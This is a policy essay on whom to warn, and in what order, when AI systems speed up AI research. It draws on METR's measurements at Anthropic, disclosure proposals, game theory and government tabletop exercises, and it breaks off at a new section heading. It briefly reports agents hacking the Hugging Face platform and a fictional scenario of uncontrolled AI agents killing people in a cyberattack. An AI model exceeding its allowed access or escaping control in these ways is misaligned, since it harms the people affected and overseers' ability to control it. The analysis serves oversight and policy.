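# Who to warn, and in what order, when AI research accelerates

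## What an AI acceleration warning is and who could receive it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This includes writing code, running experiments, finding faults in training runs and, in its most advanced form, deciding which ideas to test. The simpler parts are not new. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 report of an expert workshop, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. It is still unclear how much this speeds up AI progress as a whole. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement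 (RSI), an AI system designs its own successor without human help, and the successor then does the same in less time. The Los Angeles Times story notes that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to model improvement, while others reserve it for the fully autonomous kind, so a warning that "RSI has begun" is ambiguous unless it defines the term.

An acceleration warning is a message that the automation of AI R&D is making AI progress much faster, or soon will. Its purpose is to let the recipient act. The holder is the person or body that has the evidence and decides whom to tell. The evidence usually comes from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models.

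A warning draws a conclusion from evidence and usually includes a request. The benchmark scores of models that a company has trained but not released are raw evidence, and two competent readers can draw different conclusions from them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he argued faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. An incident report, by contrast, describes a particular event in which something has gone wrong. METR's *Featured Research* page lists one from August 2026, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator of frontier models, into how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) came to hack the software platform Hugging Face. An investigator of an incident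 has a date, a victim and logs to work from. An acceleration is a change in the rate of progress, and even the people measuring it may notice it late. Many of the lessons from 2026 about warning governments come from incidents and cyber capabilities, and they apply only partly to acceleration.

### Who holds the evidence, and why outsiders cannot see it

The first holders of a warning are the staff and executives of frontier developers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the letter included no specific justification for its claims. Employees often face this difficulty because their best evidence belongs to their employer.

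Outside evaluators and government institutes can become holders too. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access in the spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. The main government institutes are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

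Almost no one else can see the acceleration, because the relevant work happens under internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Outsiders cannot test such a model, and testing it would not settle how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks show a good deal about what models can do but nothing about how far they speed up AI development. It argues that this requires direct evidence from inside a company.

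Even an invited outsider may be unable to share what it has seen. For its largest study of acceleration so far, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants to support a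 warning with evidence, because some of the details that would convince a sceptic would also help a competitor.

### What the measurements show

Some published figures measure how much of the research AI does. The best known comes from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. When Claude leads a task, it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction while a human supervises, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Claude collaborated under closer direction on about 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

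*Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude also did the counting. One Claude agent read internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, a second examined how people had carried them out, and a third rated the AI contribution on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. No activity reached the top level. Anyone repeating the exercise would need access to the same internal messages.

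On 6 September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures work handed over, not researchers replaced. Humans had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully.

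None of this translates directly into faster progress. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind such metrics, because tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers' effort and computing power runs short. If AI did half the work instantly and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only twice as fast. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

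Figures on how quickly the models themselves improve are more telling, and METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the strongest evidence available on this. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. They compared growth before and after October 2025 in the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth of training compute as the cause, and put AI's share of the acceleration at perhaps 80%. If that share is read as a simple fraction, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9,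 and growth without it would be roughly 1.2 times the old rate. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated that as very weak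 evidence.

Sources also disagree about whether there is any acceleration. IFP notes that as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up. Much of the disagreement may arise because people have access to different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule out that explanation. According to Infobae, an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 became METR's 1.9 when those models were included. If this is right, signs of acceleration will tend to appear in public data some months after they appear in private data.

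Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this situation, and the company's position on it has changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of baseline progress happen in one. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to steepen further if it continues.

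In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated R&D, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic conceding in that version that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

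On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers progress over time. But a determination based on forecasts is harder to check than one based on scores, and Anthropic has not made its forecasts public. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

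At the end of 2026, someone with a warning to give therefore has a central estimate that AI research at one company is going about twice as fast, a wide range around that estimate, and little evidence that a recipient can inspect. Much then depends on what each recipient can find out for itself.

### The five audiences

| Audience | What it can do with a warning | How it can check | Its interest in playing down or exaggerating |
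|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Direct agencies, negotiate abroad, restrict information | CAISI or UK AISI; intelligence agencies | Plays down to protect a national lead; exaggerates to justify new powers |
| Legislators | Pass laws, fund oversight, question executives | Hearings, subpoenas, whistleblowers | Play down for local industry; exaggerate for attention or against the executive |
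| Allied and rival governments | Prepare defences, join or refuse talks | Their own institutes and intelligence services | Allies play down to keep access; rivals may cry bluff, or exaggerate to fund a race |
| Other developers | Slow down, tighten security, or copy | The same measurements on their own unreleased models | Play down to avoid rules; exaggerate to impress investors |
| The public, including press and investors | Vote, protest, scrutinise, buy or sell shares | Released models and published figures | Investors may play down; press and campaigners may exaggerate |

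The audiences best able to check a warning differ from those best able to act on it. A rival developer can compare the claim with its own internal models within days, but it cannot force anyone else to act. A head of government has much more power but relies on experts to assess the claim. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly, which suggests the think tank believes these officials have much less expert help than they need.

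Opinion had also split over an industry slowdown before METR's findings arrived. When Amodei called for one in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A recipient with a settled view will probably interpret an uncertain estimate in light of that view.

Holders also have interests. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies. Its assessment of Anthropic came out just before the company's share sale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, notes that only Anthropic can confirm the six-week training delay it announced on 30 November, and that its shares rose about 7% that morning. The commentary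 concedes that index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise proves little, but this does not weaken its point about verification.

A holder can tell these audiences one after another (sequenced disclosure) or tell them different amounts, possibly at the same time (graded disclosure). Any audience may then pass the warning on, whether or not the holder wants it to (onward disclosure).

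### What the law already requires

Existing law partly determines who receives a warning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where people face imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both the summaries and the incident reports go only to government, because the statute exempts them from California's public-records law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires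 companies to report a faster pace of research in itself. At the federal level, IFP still lists transparency about automated R&D, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as subjects on which Congress should legislate. US securities rules, which require a company selling shares to disclose its material risks, have so far led to more disclosure on this subject than any AI statute. Anthropic put its November determination in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

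## Telling audiences in order, or telling each a different amount

Suppose a developer's 20-page assessment concludes that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The developer could sequence disclosure without grading it by sending all 20 pages to the head of government on Monday, to legislators on Wednesday and to everyone else on Friday. Every audience would end up with the same document. It could instead grade disclosure without sequencing it by publishing a two-page summary at noon on Monday and sending the full text to a government institute at the same time.

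Telling audiences in order gives the first one time to respond, but it does little to protect trade secrets, because rivals still get the full report later. Telling each audience a different amount protects the details but gives nobody a head start, because everyone learns from the summary at the same time that research has sped up. A holder who wants to protect the details and also give some audiences a head start has to combine the two methods.

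### Why order matters when everyone hears in the end

By Friday, the audience that heard on Monday may have changed the situation. A head of government could have restricted exports or put guards on a data centre, and legislators would then be debating those measures as well as the evidence. Later audiences will also tend to hear the finding together with the first audience's interpretation of it, which could present "Research is going twice as fast" as a reason to slow down or as a national lead to protect. The first audience may even be able to stop the later briefings, for example by classifying the assessment on Tuesday.

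Telling the public first also has a drawback, since a developer may want to tighten its security before thieves learn that it has something new worth stealing. Whoever holds the information can always tell more people later but can't take back a disclosure, which favours telling a small group first. That argument only works if the holder remains free to tell others, and a first audience with the power to block further disclosure removes that freedom.

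Another weakness of private warnings is that they don't create common knowledge, even when everyone gets one. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Three developers, for example, might each be willing to slow down only if the other two do. If an evaluator warns each of them separately, the first knows about the danger but not whether the second has heard, so it has no reason to expect the second to slow down. If the evaluator adds that it has told the others too, the first still doesn't know whether the second knows that the first has been warned. A meeting of all three or a public announcement would remove the doubt. Private warnings also weaken accountability, because a government that received one can later act as though it hadn't.

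### When a claim is credible in public and when in private

The choice of forum also affects whether anyone should believe the warning. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses this with a simple game theory model in which one informed sender talks to two audiences. There are two possible states of the world, and each audience wants to choose the action that fits the true one. "Cheap talk" means that the sender loses nothing by speaking, the message binds nobody, and the audiences cannot check it. They therefore have to ask whether the sender would have a reason to lie.

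In this example, the sender is a developer that knows whether it is close to automating AI research, and its audiences are government officials and rival developers. The invented numbers below show what the developer gains when an audience believes the truth and acts on it. Successfully misleading an audience is worth 0, so a negative number means the developer would rather lie.

| Case | Officials learn the truth (close / not close) | Rivals learn the truth (close / not close) | Both learn it in public (close / not close) | Where the claim is credible |
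|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3 / −2 | −1 / 3 | 2 / 1 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 2 / 1 | −4 / 3 | −2 / 4 | Only in private, to officials |
| One-sided discipline | 4 / 3 | −1 / 2 | 3 / 5 | In public, and in private to officials |

In the first row, the developer wants officials to think it is close whether or not it is, perhaps because they would then help it get electricity and chips. Officials who understand this learn nothing when the developer tells them privately that it is close. The developer also wants rivals to think it is not close, so that they do not race, and rivals learn nothing from its private denials. In public, both audiences hear the same statement. If the developer is close, telling the truth gains 3 with officials and loses 1 with rivals, for a total of 2. If it is not close, telling the truth loses 2 with officials and gains 3 with rivals, for a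 total of 1. Lying would earn 0 in either case, so everyone can believe the public statement.

In the second row, by contrast, the developer would be honest with officials in private, but alerting rivals would harm it so much that it would publicly deny being close. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest treaty negotiations as another example, since leaders might try to please their home audiences and say nothing of substance if every statement were public. In the third row, the developer's interest in being honest with officials is strong enough to keep its public statements honest too, so rivals also learn something.

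A claim is credible to one audience in private if neither of the developer's two payoffs with that audience is negative. It is credible in public if neither payoff is negative when added across both audiences. A developer with reason to be honest with each audience separately therefore also has reason to be honest with both together, but the reverse does not hold.

If a developer privately tells officials "we are close" and privately tells rivals the opposite, as one would expect in the first row, neither message deserves any weight. The officials' best response is to ask the company to repeat its claim where rivals can hear it. Investors may be less useful than rivals as a second audience. A company about to sell shares may want both investors and officials to believe that it is close, in which case a public statement is no more believable than a private one.

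Even where public honesty is possible, the developer may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that without a warning, officials would prepare anyway and rivals would carry on as before. With the numbers in the first row, silence earns the developer 3 if acceleration is close, because officials act correctly and rivals stay misled. It also earns 3 if acceleration is not close, because officials prepare needlessly and rivals are right to carry on. Honesty would earn only 2 or 1. Farrell and Gibbons predict that a sender in this position may refuse to speak in public while still making meaningless statements in private. This seems to me the model's most useful prediction for acceleration warnings, because it gives a reason to require public reporting even from companies that would report honestly.

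The results depend on some strong simplifications, such as assuming only two possible states. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) describes cases with three states (say, "not close", "close" and "already there") where the sender can inform the audiences in private but nothing it says in public is credible, so honesty in private no longer guarantees honesty in public. The broader idea has some experimental support. In a laboratory version of the game, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that more information got through when honesty could be stable in theory, and that adding a second audience changed communication with the first.

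The original model also leaves out reputation, and neither audience in it cares what the other does. But officials deciding how to respond to a warning care a great deal about what rival developers will do. False statements can also carry penalties. One in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, so Anthropic's November prospectus deserves more weight than a private remark with the same content. If a private message might leak, the developer should word it as if it were public.

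### What the published schemes would tell each audience

Several groups have proposed rules for who should be told what, and all of the proposals give different audiences different amounts of information. They include much less guidance on the order in which to tell them, and most of their examples concern dangerous capabilities rather than the pace of research.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal closest to this subject. The proposal covers any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. The paper's table sorts disclosure questions by topic, and its text suggests how much to tell the public and how much to keep for independent evaluators and regulators. The table here combines the two.

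| Topic | Examples of what to disclose | For the public | For evaluators and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks relevant to AI R&D; share of internal computing that goes to internal models; differences from public models | Model-family details after a short delay; rough summaries of computing use | Model-family details first; computing figures too sensitive to summarise |
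| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | A general description of uses | The specific pipelines and how much autonomy models have |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests of safeguards; scores on misalignment tests | A redacted or general account | Details of monitors and classifiers |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff access; responses to worrying behaviour | A general summary | Which employees have access; details of audits |

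This scheme mostly tells each audience a different amount, and its only sequenced part is the delayed release of model-family details. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The share of computing that goes to internal models is probably the most informative item for someone watching for acceleration, since it can show how quickly a company is handing its research to AI. It is also one of the riskiest to publish, because rivals who saw a sudden shift might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their four priority disclosures, which cover worrying behaviour and planned responses, capability differences from public models, safety mitigations, and human review of changes to training. None of these directly measures the speed of research. Charnock and colleagues also accept that outsiders would struggle to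 verify any of the companies' reports, and say that future work should define more clearly which disclosures should be made public.

An earlier scheme, proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), separates audiences more sharply. Only government would receive details of development, including the design, computing power and techniques of current and upcoming training runs. Safety evaluations, incidents, dangerous capabilities and mitigations would go to government, other developers and independent experts, but not to the general public. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own, and the versions for developers and experts could hide which company had reported.

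An acceleration warning is hard to place in this scheme. The finding that AI has doubled the pace of research looks like a risk, which should be shared with other developers under the scheme, but the evidence for it is largely information about training runs and techniques, which should be withheld from them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. One solution is to share the conclusion with developers and the evidence only with government, but developers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. The paper also leaves open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses a threshold, and whether government should hear earlier than other recipients.

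*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes an order for disclosing capabilities that can serve both attack and defence. It borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells the maker privately so that it can be fixed before criminals hear about it. Whoever finds a dual-use capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", who may be government agencies, AI companies or other organisations able to reduce the harm. The public would hear later, to give defenders as much time as possible.

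The proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a company finds, partway through a training run, that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the company tightens its own security. Agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

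The delay in this story is useful because it gives defenders time to repair a flaw. An acceleration warning has no equivalent of a software patch. Officials could strengthen security, prepare laws or open talks with other countries, but most of those steps need cooperation from people the delay would keep uninformed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that no agency is clearly responsible for emerging risks such as model autonomy, and that for loss of control the developer may be the main responder. So the cybersecurity argument for telling government first applies here only where officials have a specific protective step to take. The proposal is also meant as a minimum, and companies and whistleblowers could still use other channels.

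A workshop of 22 experts on risk modelling also supported telling audiences different amounts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted to share general insights widely and keep detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants thought that a risk model's structure would often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. The workshop dealt with misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and with some loss-of-control risks, but did not discuss the acceleration of AI research. Applied to acceleration, this approach would mean that a company publishes how it estimated the speed-up, including which measures it used and what would change its mind, but withholds the techniques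 behind the speed-up.

Whoever the holder is, participants also wanted legal protection for people who report a risk before a remedy exists, because without it the safest course is to keep quiet. They wanted an independent body to receive reports, and cited the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

### What companies have promised

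In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate."

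This is a fairly weak promise of graded disclosure. The company judges what would increase risk, which actors it trusts and what is appropriate, and the text sets no deadline or order. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American company singles out only the US government, even if its models are used worldwide.

The safety frameworks that companies published afterwards have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company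 has broken a commitment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly tracks AI self-improvement as a source of severe risk, and commits the company to measurable thresholds and to safeguards before it deploys very capable models. But a threshold tied to deployment may apply too late for a warning about acceleration, which can happen while models are deployed only internally. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company takes account of feedback from the US government, the European Commission and others "where appropriate" when it assesses risks, but this does not commit it to alerting them.

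Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, provides for risk reports and has separate provisions on publication, redaction and external review. According to Anthropic, an April revision requires the company to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly and allows the trust to request an external review of a risk report. The trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, could therefore become an early audience for a warning, with some influence over the company but no public authority.

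### How Claude Mythos Preview became known

The release of information about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is an example of staged disclosure, though it mainly concerned cyber capability rather than the acceleration of AI research.

Anthropic's own staff were the first audience. Before deploying the model widely within the company, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test whether it behaved as intended. Staff then used it extensively during the later stages of its development, Charnock and colleagues note. METR evaluated an early version in March, so at least one outside organisation had direct evidence before the public did. In April, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and described a large jump in cyber capability, although it had not released the model. Congressional briefings took place the same month. On 8 May, METR added its result to its public chart. It estimated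 that the model could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

Audiences learned about the model at different times and got different levels of access to it. Staff had the model before the evaluator did, and the evaluator had it before the public heard the results. In April, the public could read about the model's abilities but could not test them. These dates do not show when the White House or national AI institutes first heard, so the case is poor evidence for or against telling a head of government before everyone else.

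Anthropic also disclosed that its staff reported being about four times as productive on average because of the model. Unlike the cyber findings, this figure identified no specific weakness for outsiders to repair. Someone who read only about the cyber risk could easily have missed the more general warning about acceleration.

OpenAI moved faster in August with its model Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Officials could therefore have known of that conclusion at most a day before the public did. OpenAI could publish so quickly partly because it announced the possibility without waiting to confirm it. A holder with uncertain evidence of acceleration could also announce the possibility, and give evaluators the details while they work out how large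 the effect is.

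## Telling the head of government first

The usual candidate for a head start is the head of government, a president or prime minister, together with the officials who work directly for that person. The argument for telling them first has four premises:

1. Some useful responses to an acceleration need the power of the state.
2. Those responses take time to prepare, so the state has to hear early.
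3. Only the executive, the branch that the head of government leads, can act quickly enough.
4. Telling the public at the same time would cost more than it gains.

The claims about state power and preparation time are fairly strong, but they only support telling the government at some point. The case for telling its leader first depends on the weaker claims about speed and publicity.

### What only a state can do, and how early it has to start

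A developer can slow its own work without anyone's permission, as Anthropic said it was doing when it announced its six-week training delay, but it cannot restrict chip exports, negotiate with China or make its competitors slow down.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development later. The plan he considers is the most demanding thing a state might want to do. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let each other verify compliance. Existing models could keep running.

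The plan relies on controlling training because controlling use is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. A model that can automate AI research could therefore drive rapid progress on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because a government has no known way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments need to know when to act before AI systems can automate AI research. He considers the creation of such a model and continued improvement in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could still undo the political influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections.

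One objection is that nobody can tell a leader how much time is left. Barnett accepts this, writing that there are no clear points of no return and that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. He answers that governments should act early, starting with fairly cheap steps such as tracking chips. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a dramatic private warning, because the advice to start early applies with or without one. Regular reports would be more useful to a government than a single alert.

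Barnett also writes about governments rather than their leaders. He recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and possibly permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These channels would normally lead to an agency. A lasting US ban on large training runs would probably need a law, which a president cannot pass alone. So a holder who accepts all of Barnett's reasoning could still tell an agency or Congress first.

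### How quickly officials act when they get the news

A president can call in agencies, company executives and foreign leaders on the same day, while a legislature has to debate. But officials also have to understand the warning, and some evidence on how they cope comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It runs tabletop exercises in which players respond to a fictional AI crisis. By October 2025 it had run 52 across nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team.

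The scenario closest to an acceleration warning is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players advised the US president. They first received intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at any intellectual task. In the second round, a leading US company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

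*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players had to judge whether the company's technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly what an AGI would mean. Players who worried most about China wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

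An executive can therefore move quickly, but partly by leaving out the people who would normally check its decisions. It is also uncertain what the executive will decide to do. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A developer may want this kind of help, so officials should discount its private claims until someone else has checked them.

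RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is less relevant because it begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players later learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The scenario still provides the clearest account of how the exercises work. *Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes two-hour sessions with at least ten players, who need no preparation. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, an expert briefs the players, and the crisis changes in a second round. Across four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They also wanted a much faster way to analyse AI models, and many noted that most people who could do this worked for private companies.

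European officials had similar difficulties. RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, ran one exercise in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a second model with few safeguards appeared. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials without agreed thresholds spent their time debating what they were facing. They also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share.

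These exercises are weak evidence about real decisions. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the same run, and the other 33 were analysts. Players knew their choices had no real consequences, and RAND's reports summarise the discussions without counting how many players favoured each option. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. None of the exercises compared a government that heard first with one that heard at the same time as everyone else. The finding that officials could not check technical claims for themselves is more convincing, because it recurred in different countries and in quite different crises. It suggests that a leader would spend most of the first days after a warning finding out whether it was true.

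### What early publicity costs

Publicity alerts thieves and rivals, and it can force a leader to take a position before understanding the evidence. In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed how the public would react, and at first they mainly wanted to prevent panic.

Much of this harm has already been done, because METR's estimate for Anthropic is public. Keeping a second company's similar finding secret would protect very little. But if a company found a much larger change, such as a model that could do all of the company's research unaided, a few days of silence while it secured the model could be worthwhile. That is a reason for a short delay with a definite end, and the company needs the time as much as the head of government does.

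Secrecy also makes it politically harder to act. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and thinks that growing dependence on AI could turn the public against restraint too. A leader who acted on a private warning would have to ask for expensive restrictions without being able to explain them. If the response needs votes, budgets or the cooperation of other companies, the leader has to reveal the reason before much of the response can begin.

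In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a broad warning or staying silent. A warning about AI acceleration has fewer obvious recipients for such information, mainly the security teams that protect the models and perhaps the companies that supply the chips.

### Whom to tell within the executive

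A holder rarely gets to speak to the leader in person, so the warning usually goes to an office. The choice of office affects who checks the warning and what happens next.

| Recipient | What it can check | To whom it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body (CAISI, UK AISI) | Model capabilities; the speed-up itself if it gets the company's internal data | The commerce secretary in the US; the technology secretary in the UK | Cannot order other agencies to act |
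| Intelligence agency | Rival programmes abroad and attempts at theft; little about a domestic company's productivity | The president in the US, with oversight by Congress; a secretary of state in the UK | May restrict who else can see the warning |
| Minister or department head | Whatever the department's experts can check | The president in the US; the prime minister and Parliament in the UK | May see the warning mainly as a trade or defence matter |
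| Leader's office | Almost nothing without help | The leader | May filter the warning for political reasons |

A technical body is best placed to check the evidence, and the leader's office to act on it. A holder can write to both on the same day, sending the data to the technical body and a two-page summary to the leader's office. Each message should mention the other, so that the leader's staff know whom to ask and the technical body's experts know they may be asked. Writing to both takes almost no time and makes it harder for one official to lose the warning.

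### The US executive in late 2026

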